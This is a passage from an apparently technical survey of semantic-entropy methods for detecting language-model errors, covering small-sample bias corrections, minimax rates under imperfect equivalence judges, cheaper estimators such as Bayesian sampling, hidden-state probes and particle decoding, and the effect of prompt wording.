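| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (questions with several right answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The full correction reduced the error by about one-third to two-thirds in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The reference value is probably also slightly too low, because even 100 answers can miss some meanings.

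The correction sometimes overestimates entropy. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B gave 100 answers with only two meanings, one of them very rare, and the rare one happened to appear among the first ten answers. The reference entropy was below 0.05, and the corrected estimate was about ten times as high.

The correction also magnifies false splits by the judge. If all ten answers mean the same thing but the judge splits one off, the uncorrected estimate is 0.33 instead of 0. The Good–Turing correction raises it to 0.53, because the split-off answer counts as evidence of further unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the clusters as given.

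### Estimating the unseen probability

*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all meanings absent from the sample. The Good–Turing estimate is $f_1/M$, where $f_1$ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once among the $M$ sampled answers. It is zero when no meaning appears exactly once and one when every meaning does, and both values are usually wrong.

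SENECA starts from the fact that a meaning with probability $p$ is absent from $M$ answers with probability $(1-p)^M$. The average missing mass is therefore the sum of $p(1-p)^M$ over all meanings. Since the true probabilities are unknown, the method fills them in from a guess $m$ for the missing mass. It shrinks the observed shares to $(1-m)\hat p_i$ and divides $m$ equally among $u$ unseen meanings, where $u$ comes from a separate estimate of how many meanings exist. The sum then becomes

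$$\mu(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1-m)\hat p_i\,\bigl(1-(1-m)\hat p_i\bigr)^M + m\left(1-\frac{m}{u}\right)^M$$

The estimate is the value of $m$ for which $\mu(m) = m$, so that the guess and the resulting missing mass are equal. A program finds it by repeated adjustment. The last step computes the entropy with the previous method's formula, using $1-m$ in place of $c$.

For the clusters of six, three and one, suppose that one meaning is unseen. If we guess that its probability is 0.05, the expected unseen probability comes out at 0.075, so the guess is too low. The guess and the result agree at about 0.081, compared with a Good–Turing estimate of 0.1. The corrected entropy is then 1.05 nats.

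McCabe and Huang tested the method on 72 artificial distributions with 2 to 50 categories, where the true entropy is known. They drew ten items at a time and repeated each test 1,000 times. When there were more categories than draws, the root-mean-square error averaged 1.18 without correction, 0.69 with the Good–Turing correction and 0.52 with SENECA. With ten categories or fewer, the averages were 0.35, 0.29 and 0.28. Short factual questions are probably closer to this second case, since ten answers in the TriviaQA experiment by Kuhn and colleagues had about two to four distinct meanings on average.

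No estimator is unbiased for every distribution, and SENECA makes no correction when every answer falls into one cluster. Other ways to deal with small samples include Bayesian methods, which add prior assumptions about the distribution, and adaptive methods, which vary $M$ by question.

### When the judge is weak

Three mathematical papers from October and November 2026 drop the assumption that the clusters are correct. They derive minimax rates, which describe how quickly the worst-case error of the best possible method can shrink. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments* (Yu and Liu, 2026) models $M$ answers, each with one of at most $K$ meanings, and a judge that compares every pair. The judge declares two answers equivalent with probability $q + \Delta$ if their meanings match and $q$ if they differ. It is perfect when $q = 0$ and $\Delta = 1$,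 and useless when $\Delta = 0$. The model assumes that $q$ and $\Delta$ are known and that errors on different pairs are independent.

Whether clustering works depends on $M\Delta^2$, which measures how much comparing an answer with all the others reveals about its meaning. The judge that Kuhn and colleagues tested was right on 93% of their TriviaQA sample. If it is equally accurate on matching and differing pairs, $\Delta$ is 0.86 and $M\Delta^2$ is 7.4 for ten answers. On garbled answers its accuracy was 61%, which lowers $\Delta$ to 0.22 and $M\Delta^2$ to 0.5.

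*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves that an entropy estimate from spectral clustering converges to the entropy of the sampled answers' true meanings as the number of answers grows, provided that the judge is reliable enough and the number of meanings is known and fixed. This convergence removes the effect of the judge's mistakes but does not correct the bias that comes from sampling few answers.

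Yu and Liu study the opposite case, in which $M\Delta^2$ tends to zero. Sorting the answers by meaning becomes hopeless, but estimating the entropy may still be possible, because it depends only on how common each meaning is. Their method scores pairs of answers without clustering them. Each pair's score is $(A-q)/\Delta$, where $A$ is 1 if the judge declares the pair equivalent and 0 if not. The score averages 1 for pairs that match in meaning and 0 for the rest. If $q$ is 0.3, $\Delta$ is 0.1 and the judge declares 34% of pairs equivalent, the estimated chance that two answers match is (0.34 − 0.3)/0.1, or 0.4. To estimate the chance that three or more answers all share a meaning, the method multiplies the scores along links that join them. It uses these chances, for groups of two up to $K$ answers, to solve for the probabilities of the meanings, and then computes the entropy.

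Ten answers are far too few for such a judge. They form 45 pairs, so the 34% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.1 gives a standard error of 0.7 in a probability that must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 9,000 pairs, which requires about 135 answers, and the larger groups are even harder to estimate.

The main result uses the quantity $N = M^K\Delta^{2K-2}$, which combines the number of answers with the judge's strength. Let $s$ be the largest number of meanings that may be rare, in the sense that their probability is below a fixed threshold. Yu and Liu prove that the smallest achievable worst-case squared error shrinks as follows:

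| Meanings that may be rare | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|
| None | $1/N$ |
| One | $\log^2(e+N)/N$ |
| $s$, if two or more | $N^{-1/s}$ |

These asymptotic rates hold up to constant factors as $M$ grows and $\Delta$ shrinks, with $q$ kept away from 0 and 1. They show how the required number of answers scales, but not how many answers a particular question needs.

**Strength of the judge.** An estimate can converge on the true entropy only if $N$ grows without limit, so the number of answers $M$ must grow faster than $\Delta^{-(2K-2)/K}$. When $\Delta$ halves, keeping $N$ constant takes 2.5 times as many answers if there are three meanings ($K=3$), 2.8 times as many if there are four, and nearly four times as many if there are many meanings.

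Rare meanings slow convergence but don't change the condition for it. With five possible meanings, cutting the squared error to a quarter takes about 1.3 times as many answers if none is rare and 3.0 times as many if four may be rare. Entropy changes steeply with probability when the probability is near zero, so several rare meanings can shift the entropy noticeably while hardly changing how often answers match.

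### When the judge's errors depend on the answers

A judge may recognize short paraphrases more reliably than long ones. In *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Yu and Liu (2026) let the chance of recognizing a match vary by meaning. The judge labels two answers with meaning $c$ as equivalent with probability $q + \Delta w_c$, where $w_c$ is a known sensitivity.

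This makes the problem harder for almost every set of sensitivities, even if every $w_c$ is at least 1, which makes the judge at least as good as the uniform one on every meaning. Knowing the sensitivities isn't enough, because the correction depends on an answer's meaning, which is unknown. With $K$ meanings, the condition for convergence becomes the one for a uniform judge with $2K-1$ meanings.

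The hardest cases no longer involve rare meanings. For sensitivities of 1, 2 and 4, they lie near the probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, where more sensitive recognition of the less frequent meanings exactly offsets their lower frequency. The paper gives two distributions near this point, with entropies of 0.838 and 0.896, that cannot be distinguished from each other using the average scores of linked groups of up to four answers.

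The rate of false matches can vary too, since a judge may confuse similar meanings more often than unrelated ones. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes questions with three possible meanings and lets the error rate depend on the pair of meanings. The table compares the asymptotic results for that case.

| Type of judge, three meanings | Worst-case squared error | $M$ must grow faster than |
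|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $1/M$ | No condition |
| Same errors for all meanings | $(M^3\Delta^4)^{-1/2}$ | $\Delta^{-4/3}$ |
| Errors vary by pair | $(M^4\Delta^6)^{-1/3}$ | $\Delta^{-3/2}$ or $\Delta^{-8/5}$ |
| Sensitivity varies by meaning | $(M^5\Delta^8)^{-1/5}$ | $\Delta^{-8/5}$ |

The pair-dependent row covers a broad class of judges, but not all of them. It has two conditions because the class contains two kinds of judge. For one kind, two distributions with different entropies look the same in these scores for groups of up to four answers and can be told apart only with groups of five. These judges, about three-quarters of a random sample from the class, need the faster growth in $M$.

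All these results assume that the judge's error rates are known, but measuring them requires labeled pairs of answers. The results also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful for a real judge, because an odd phrasing that misleads it in one comparison is likely to mislead it in others.

### Better entropy estimates and error detection

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the questions. Adding 0.15 nats to every score or doubling every score leaves AUROC unchanged. The first-order bias is the same for any two questions with the same number of meanings, so removing it does not change their order. A more accurate entropy estimate improves error detection only if it moves questions the model got wrong above questions it got right.

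If ten answers to one question split five to five, and ten answers to another split eight, one and one, the uncorrected scores are 0.69 and 0.64. The Good–Turing correction leaves the first at 0.69 but raises the second to 1.00, which reverses their order. The theory does not show which question the model is more likely to have answered wrongly.

McCabe and Huang tested error detection on five models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters and six datasets. Five corrected estimators, including SENECA and James–Stein, had higher pooled AUROCs than either the discrete or the standard version of semantic entropy, but the five AUROCs differed by at most about 0.00055. In the simulations with more categories than draws, James–Stein's estimation error averaged 1.10, about twice SENECA's 0.52, yet the two were practically tied at detecting errors.

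McCabe and colleagues found a similar gap when they ranked eleven methods by how often each beat the others across models and datasets. The Good–Turing entropy correction reduced the squared error by 19% to 40%, depending on the dataset, but its plausible ranks were seventh to eleventh, the same as without correction. The plausible ranks were fourth to fifth for the full entropy correction, first to third for the spectral count and kernel language entropy, and first to fourth for the estimated alphabet size. These ranks do not show how large the differences in AUROC were.

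The spectral count also came first in the SENECA experiment, although it estimates the number of meanings rather than the entropy. This is probably because it uses the judge's entailment probabilities, which let it give different scores to questions whose ten answers all fall into one cluster. Any method that uses only the cluster sizes must give those questions the same score.

An accurate entropy estimate matters more when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold. For the question with four equally likely meanings, the average score exceeds a threshold of 1.1 nats with ten answers but not with five, so only the ten-answer average would flag the question. A correction reduces this dependence on the number of answers, $M$.

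Even the exact entropy measures only how much the answers vary in meaning, and this variation is not always a sign of error. For example, a model asked to name a continent can choose evenly among seven correct answers, which gives an entropy of 1.95 nats.

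## Experiments with fewer sampled answers or none

Computing semantic entropy from ten sampled answers requires generating about eleven times as much text as a plain answer. Researchers have tried to reduce the amount of generated text by extracting more information from each sampled answer, training a classifier to predict the entropy without sampling, and reusing text that a decoder has already produced for another purpose.

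### A prior and token probabilities

Discrete semantic entropy uses only the cluster sizes, so with one sampled answer it is 0 for every question. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) use a Bayesian approach to get a usable score from a single answer. They treat the true shares of the meanings as unknown and compute a probability distribution over them, which gives a distribution for the semantic entropy. Its mean is the uncertainty score, and its variance measures how precise the score is.

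Suppose first that the number of possible meanings, $K$, is known. The calculation starts from a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. The prior has the same effect as adding $a$ imaginary answers to each meaning before sampling begins. If $n_j$ of the $M$ sampled answers have meaning $j$, the expected entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(Ka + M + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{a + n_j}{Ka + M}\,\psi(a + n_j + 1)$$

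where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. In the sotorasib example, the clusters have six, three and one answers. With $a = 1$ and room for a fourth, unseen meaning, the expected entropy is 1.07 nats, compared with 0.90 from the cluster sizes alone. The prior therefore offsets some of the small-sample bias.

Token probabilities set a minimum for each share. If a model gives "G12C" with probability 0.30 and "KRAS G12C" with probability 0.25, the meaning they express must have a share of at least 0.55. The share may be larger because other wordings could express the same meaning. The estimator discards all combinations of shares that violate these minimums. The formula above no longer applies, so the estimator averages the entropy over many random combinations that satisfy the minimums. This takes negligible time compared with generating another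 answer.

These minimums make a single answer informative. For a question with two possible meanings and $a = 1$, the expected entropy after one answer is 0.50 nats if the calculation ignores the answer's probability. If the model gave that answer with probability 0.9, the entropy can't exceed 0.33 and its expected value falls to 0.19. If the probability was 0.3, the expected value stays at about 0.50.

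In practice the number of meanings, $K$, is unknown. Ciosek and colleagues count how many meanings occur for each question in a training set and use the frequencies of these counts as a prior on $K$. They then rule out values of $K$ smaller than the number of meanings already seen and average the results over the rest.

The system draws another answer as long as the variance of the entropy is above a chosen threshold, so hard questions get more answers. In the two-meaning example, the standard deviation after one answer is about 0.09 nats when the answer's probability is 0.9 and 0.19 when it is 0.3. With a threshold equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.1, sampling stops after one answer in the first case and continues in the second.

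Ciosek and colleagues tested the estimator on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B with four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Google queries and arithmetic word problems. For each combination of model and dataset, they generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions, using 200 of the questions for the prior and the other 800 for testing. They also fixed two bugs in the code of the *Nature* study. One occasionally put identical strings into different clusters. The other let the probabilities of the sampled answers add up to more than one, which would make it impossible to satisfy all the minimums at once.

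The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 combinations when every question gets the same number of sampled answers.

| Estimator | One answer | Two answers | Five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Standard semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The Bayesian score's advantage is large with one or two sampled answers and small with five. These counts exclude the low-temperature answer that the score is used to check, so sampling one answer still means generating two. With one sampled answer, the Bayesian score depends only on that answer's probability and needs no entailment judge. It did worse with Mistral, where the log-probability of the low-temperature answer alone gave a higher AUROC on three of the four datasets.

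Letting the number of answers vary saves more. In the published version of their paper, Ciosek and colleagues report that their method needs 53% as many samples as the *Nature* study to reach the same AUROC, or about five answers per question instead of ten. The figure was 59% in a draft from before the paper's acceptance.

The saving has drawbacks. The model's provider must disclose token probabilities, and the prior requires sampled answers to a set of training questions, though not correctness labels. With 200 questions and 100 answers each, that is up to 20,000 answers for each model and dataset. Using the stopping rule also loses some of the time that parallel sampling saves. The experiment replayed stored answers and did not measure this delay.

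The minimums also become less useful as answers get longer. A long answer has a low total probability even if every other likely answer is a paraphrase of it. The method should therefore save less on full sentences than on short answers.

### Steering the samples toward new meanings

Ordinary sampling often repeats a meaning that is already in the sample. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, keep the Dirichlet prior and the probability minimums but choose later answers so that they are more likely to differ in meaning. Their method works as follows:

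1. Draw one ordinary answer. For each token, measure how much the answer's meaning changes when that token is removed. In "It targets KRAS G12C", removing "C" should matter much more than removing "It".
2. Compute the answer's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of its tokens, giving more weight to the important ones. Use the result as the mean of a Poisson prior on the number of meanings. If the important tokens each have probability 0.25, the mean is 4. If they each have probability 0.95, it is about 1.
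3. Pick one of the answers so far, replace an important token with one of the model's three most likely alternatives, and let the model continue from there.
4. Add the new answer to a meaning cluster, but count it only in proportion to the probability of the replacement token. If "D" had probability 0.2, an answer with "G12D" adds 0.2 to its cluster instead of 1. Then rescale the counts so that their total still grows by one per answer.
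5. Recalculate the mean and variance of the entropy, and repeat from step 3 until the variance is below the threshold.

The reduced weight in step 4 is necessary because the program forced an unlikely token into the answer. Without the reduction, rare meanings would look common and the entropy would be too high. The Poisson prior comes from the question itself, so this method doesn't need the training questions that Ciosek and colleagues used.

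Sun and colleagues tested the new method on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B with four question datasets. They set the variance threshold so that the average number of answers per question matched the fixed number the other methods used. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the new method's AUROC was 0.80 with two answers and 0.86 with five. Ordinary semantic entropy reached 0.70 with two answers and 0.80 with five, so it needed five answers to match the new method's score with two.

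Sun and colleagues claim in their published abstract that their method uses about 50% fewer samples when the sampling budget is low and improves AUROC by 12.6% on average. The 12.6% is a relative gain, corresponding to a rise with two sampled answers from 0.71 for the strongest competing method to 0.80 for theirs. The competing method, by Aichberger and colleagues, also replaces tokens but draws a fixed number of answers.

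Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA.

| Version | AUROC, two answers | AUROC, five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| Without token replacement | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| Without the question-specific prior | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Bayesian, same number of answers for every question | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Ordinary semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.866 |

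Sun and colleagues did not test the estimator of Ciosek and colleagues. The closest version they tested was their own method without token replacement, which with two answers achieves about two-thirds of the full method's gain over ordinary semantic entropy. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the Bayesian calculation and the varying number of answers rather than from steering.

Sun and colleagues labeled the questions in a way that favors methods that detect variation. GPT-4.1 judged three answers per question, and the question counted as an error if any answer was wrong. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time gets all three right only 51% of the time, so this rule counts much of its variation as error. The rule applied to every method in the comparison, but it makes the AUROCs hard to compare with those from studies that judge one answer. Some of the scores also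 depend on very few correct answers. Llama-2-7B failed on 98.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, so its AUROC of 0.96 there depends on how the remaining 1.5% ranked against the rest.

The method also requires more control over the model, because the operator must read the probabilities of alternative tokens, force one of them into an answer and resume generation from there. Choosing the variance threshold takes some trial runs, because the same threshold leads to different numbers of sampled answers on different questions. With an average of five answers per question, many CoQA questions needed only one or two, while most SimpleQA questions used nearly all the answers allowed.

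### Predicting the entropy from hidden states

Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024. These probes use a model's hidden states to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. Training them requires a set of questions but no reference answers. For each question, the model produces one greedy answer, and the program saves the hidden state at a particular layer and token. The model then samples ten more answers at temperature 1, and the program computes their discrete semantic entropy.

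The program then divides the entropies into high and low groups, choosing the cutoff that minimizes the total squared distance between the values and their group's mean. If five questions had entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 1.9, the cutoff would fall between 0.5 and 1.6. A logistic regression then learns to predict the group from the saved hidden state.

Kossen and colleagues tried the probe at two positions. The first is the last token of the answer before the end marker, so the probe runs after the model has answered. The second is the last token of the question, which allows a prediction before the model has written anything. A system could use this second version to decline a question without generating an answer.

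The probes predicted the high and low groups well. For short answers, the AUROC on this task was between 0.7 and 0.95 in the later layers, depending on the model and dataset, and only slightly lower when the probe read the question alone. Question type explains some of this success. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers, so a probe can score well there just by recognizing them.

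A further experiment gives better evidence that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA questions without source passages and then added the passages, which contain the answers. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too.

Kossen and colleagues also compared how well their entropy probes and otherwise identical probes trained on correctness labels predicted wrong answers. When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the two types performed about equally, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and +0.03 depending on the model. When the test dataset was absent from training, the entropy probes did better by 0.02 to 0.11. They suggest that a model's hidden states encode its uncertainty directly because uncertainty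 is an internal property, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model. Another possible reason is that probes trained on correctness learn which topics in the training data are difficult, which doesn't help on other datasets. On new datasets, the entropy probes did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten answers.

The probes require sampling during training instead of during use. Training on 2,000 questions takes 20,000 sampled answers, the same number that ordinary semantic entropy needs to check 2,000 questions. After that, checking each further question takes almost no extra computation. But a new model requires a new probe, and users of a commercial chat service usually can't build one because they lack access to the model's weights and activations.

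A drawback of this training target is that errors the model repeats in all ten samples go into the low-uncertainty group, so training doesn't teach the probe to flag them. Probes trained on correctness don't have this limitation, which is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that such probes kept a good part of their accuracy on repeated errors.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included entropy probes as a baseline in tests on agents that could search for information over up to six steps before answering. The questions came from HotpotQA and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions with several implicit steps. Every estimator scored the same 1,024 answers in each setting.

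| AUROC | HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten sampled runs | 0.753 | 0.830 | 0.692 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.690 | 0.788 | 0.670 |
| Token entropy | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.660 |

The probe's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.06 lower than that of semantic entropy, but it avoided ten additional agent runs, each with its own searches, so the loss could be acceptable. Token entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, requires no training and no extra answers, and it beat the probe in both HotpotQA settings. Shi and colleagues' own estimator, which they trained on correctness labels, scored highest in all three settings. They ran the probe as a baseline and had little reason to optimize it, so a better-tuned version might do better.

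### Entropy from particle decoding

Some systems already generate several answers at once to improve accuracy, and an uncertainty score can reuse that work. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, do this for power sampling, which makes a model favor its most probable answers. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1, then rescales the results to sum to one. With $\alpha = 4$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.940, 0.059 and 0.001.

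No program can list every possible answer, so the decoder approximates this distribution with a set of partial answers called particles. It extends all of them one token at a time and gives each particle a weight. When a few particles have most of the weight, it copies those and drops others.

The weights also contain information about entropy. To rescale the probabilities exactly, one would need the sum of $P(y \mid x)^\alpha$ over all complete answers $y$, called $Z_\alpha$. This sum determines the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$, a generalization of ordinary entropy that equals $\log Z_\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The decoder computes estimates of the parts of $Z_\alpha$ at every step and normally throws them away. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues keep them. For answers of $T$ tokens, their basic score is

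$$SRE_\alpha = -\,\frac{\log \bar w_1 + \log \bar w_2 + \dots + \log \bar w_T}{\alpha - 1}$$

where $\bar w_t$ is the average, over all particles, of the factor that updates a particle's weight at step $t$. Apart from adjustments near the start of decoding, this factor is the sum of the particle's next-token probabilities, each raised to the power $\alpha$. If all particles have next-token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a step with $\alpha = 4$ adds 0.66 nats. A step where the next token is certain adds nothing.

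Entropy of any order can be computed from the same next-token probabilities, and order 1/2 worked best. High-order entropies depend almost entirely on the probability of the most likely token, while order-1/2 entropy also responds to how the remaining probability is spread. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, replacing the last two with four tokens of probability 0.1 each raises the order-4 entropy only from 0.66 to 0.68 nats, but raises the order-1/2 entropy from 0.99 to 1.43 nats.

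Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the scores on 500 problems from each of two mathematics datasets, the harder MATH500 and the grade-school set GSM8K. They used 32 particles and four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Signal | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Order-1/2 entropy | 0.83–0.88 | 0.66–0.78 |
| Log-probability of the returned answer | 0.80–0.86 | 0.64–0.74 |
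| Mean token entropy | 0.39–0.71 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Agreement among particles | 0.55–0.70 | 0.63–0.72 |
| Length of the answer | 0.68–0.85 | 0.48–0.63 |

The order-1/2 entropy beat log-probability for every model on both datasets, by 0.02 to 0.04. On GSM8K, mean token entropy beat the order-1/2 entropy for two models, though those differences were not statistically significant. The order-1/2 entropy still beat log-probability when the comparison included only answers of similar length. This check matters because length was a strong signal on MATH500, and a sum over tokens grows with length.

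Particles often start as copies of one another, so their answers agree more than independent answers would. The low scores for agreement are therefore not evidence against ordinary repeated sampling. The experiment did not include semantic entropy from independent answers.

The score also measures something different from semantic entropy because it has no clustering step. Two derivations that reach the same result count as different outcomes, so the score, like naive entropy, can be high even when the model would almost always give the same answer. All the tests used mathematics problems, so they don't show how much this matters for factual questions.

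The score adds little computation only when the system would run the particle decoder anyway. In that case, it requires computing one extra number per step and generating no additional text. If the system normally generates a single answer, switching to 32 particles means generating roughly 32 answers, more than semantic entropy usually needs. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also computed the order-1/2 sum along the returned answer alone, and it still beat log-probability by 0.013 to 0.033. However, that answer came from a particle run, and they did not test systems that decode a single answer from the start.

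The score can also reduce the computation needed for particle decoding itself. In a test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the system first ran every problem with 8 particles, then reran those with high entropy using 64. Over three repetitions, this matched the accuracy of running every problem with 64 particles, while using 34.2% fewer particles on average. But that figure assumes the best share of problems to rerun was chosen for each repetition, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. Rerunning a fixed 60% of problems saved 27.5%.

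Even this saving doesn't depend much on the new score. Choosing the problems by log-probability saved 32.5% under the same best-case rule, while the order-1/2 entropy, the better error detector, saved only 22.5%. Using 64 particles instead of 8 also added little accuracy, raising the share of problems solved from 75.1% to 76.6%.

### What each method requires

The table below lists what each of the four methods requires. Their results come from different models, questions and ways of labeling errors, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The number of answers excludes the one returned to the user, except for particle decoding, where that answer is one of the particles.

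| Method | Answers at test time | Access needed | Training data needed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian semantic entropy (Ciosek and colleagues) | Varies by question; works with one | Token probabilities | Sampled answers to 200 questions, no correctness labels | Same AUROC as the *Nature* method with 53% of the samples |
| Adaptive sampling with token replacement (Sun and colleagues) | Varies by question; tested at averages of two and five | Token probabilities and control over generation | None, apart from trial runs to set the threshold | Mean AUROC 0.80 with two answers, against 0.70 for semantic entropy |
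| Semantic entropy probe (Kossen and colleagues) | None | Hidden states | Ten sampled answers per training question, no correctness labels | AUROC 0.67–0.79 in the agent tests of Shi and colleagues, against 0.69–0.83 for semantic entropy |
| Order-1/2 entropy from particle decoding (Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues) | No extra answers if the system already runs particles; 32 particles in the main test | Next-token probabilities inside the decoder | None | AUROC 0.83–0.88 on MATH500 and 0.66–0.78 on GSM8K |

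## Experiments that vary the wording of the prompt

Semantic entropy depends on the exact prompt, because the probability of each meaning, $P(C_i \mid x)$, is conditioned on $x$, the full text the model receives, including any instructions and worked examples. Rewording the question can therefore change the distribution over answers, an effect called prompt sensitivity. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) points out that the uncertainty measured with one prompt may not reflect the model's uncertainty about what the prompt means. Drawing more answers to the same prompt doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate for that wording more precise. For this reason, some methods sample across paraphrases.

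### How wording affects the score

Rewording a prompt most directly affects token probabilities, and part of this effect is harmless. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that assesses a patient. One prompt leads it to give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. A reworded prompt with the same information changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. If the other probabilities stay at 0.25 for routine follow-up, 0.10 for insufficient information and 0.05 for anything else, the entropy over phrases rises from 1.37 to 1.42 nats, but semantic entropy stays at 1.03 because the two urgent phrases share a cluster.

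Clustering does not remove the effect of wording when probability moves between meanings, and semantic entropy can stay almost the same even when the most probable answer changes. If the new wording moved a probability of 0.20 from the urgent phrases to routine follow-up, semantic entropy would rise only to 1.11, but the most probable recommendation would change.

Instructions about the form of an answer can change the clusters even if the model's knowledge stays the same. In the BSkyB example, where the judge put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate clusters, suppose that six of ten answers give the year and four the full date. The discrete entropy is then 0.67 nats. An instruction to give only the year would reduce it to 0. Requiring the full date might do the same, or it might reveal uncertainty about the day. If the ten answers then split five, three and two among different days, the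 entropy is 1.03 nats. The increase is reasonable because the full date is harder to give, but it would mislead a user who only wanted the year. Requiring full sentences has a similar effect, because each added detail is another point on which two answers can differ.

An instruction can also change whether the model answers at all. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then asked them again with paraphrases and different instructions. On 2% of the questions a model first got wrong, it never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. Adding an instruction that invited the reply "I don't know" raised this share to 32%. If all ten sampled answers are "I don't know", they form a single cluster and semantic entropy is 0, whereas ten different guesses would get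 the maximum score. A system that allows such replies therefore has to count them separately.

Wording also determines how many answers are acceptable. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that asks for some Americans who won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The official answer is Feynman and Michelson. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Feynman and Enrico Fermi, who was born in Italy and later became a US citizen, and the benchmark counts this as an error. In free text, a model could name many other correct pairs of laureates, and semantic entropy would put nearly every pair in its own cluster. Asking for the winner in a particular year would remove most of that variation without changing the model's knowledge.

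The entailment judge normally receives the question along with the answers, so rewording the question changes the judge's input as well as the model's. If the judge is a prompted language model, its instructions can also affect the entropy. A judge told to ignore differences in precision might group "1998" with "1 October 1998", so two teams that collected identical answers but instructed the judge differently could report different entropies. The wording of the prompt that grades answers as right or wrong can also change the results, but it affects the correctness labels, not the uncertainty score.

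### Why a small change can matter inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analyze how two prompts with the same meaning come to have different token probabilities. They treat the probability of the next token $y$ as a function of the model's hidden state $h$. If the two prompts produce hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, a first-order approximation gives

$$\bigl|\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0)\bigr| \lesssim \bigl\|\nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0)\bigr\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

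The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability responds to changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two states. If their product were close to zero, rewording would have almost no effect. For Llama-3.2-3B on a set of science questions, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, while the steepness fell, but not enough to offset this growth.

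A large bound shows only that a large effect is possible, and a linear approximation is least reliable when the states are far apart. Liu and Chu also contrast the language model with an image classifier, whose vectors for images of the same class moved closer together through most of its layers. The comparison is loose because they scaled the classifier's vectors to length one, which limits the distance between them to 2, so the language model's figure of 70 must be on another scale. They got better evidence by forcing the language model's two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced its sensitivity to the prompt.

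The same paper compares the influence of the question with that of the template, the fixed text around it. Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and recorded the logit of the correct answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They divided the variance of this logit between template and question. The template explained more of the variance than the question did in 9 of 11 models, all except the small and medium versions of GPT-2.

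This doesn't mean that answers depend more on the template than on the question, because a template that raised the logits of all tokens equally would add variance in this analysis without changing any probabilities. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's processing even when its answer stays the same. They split the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. For instance, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. Then they made small changes to the prompt template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In example questions where the answer didn't change, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign, more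 than doubled or fell by more than half. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so this doesn't show that the answer probabilities moved as much.

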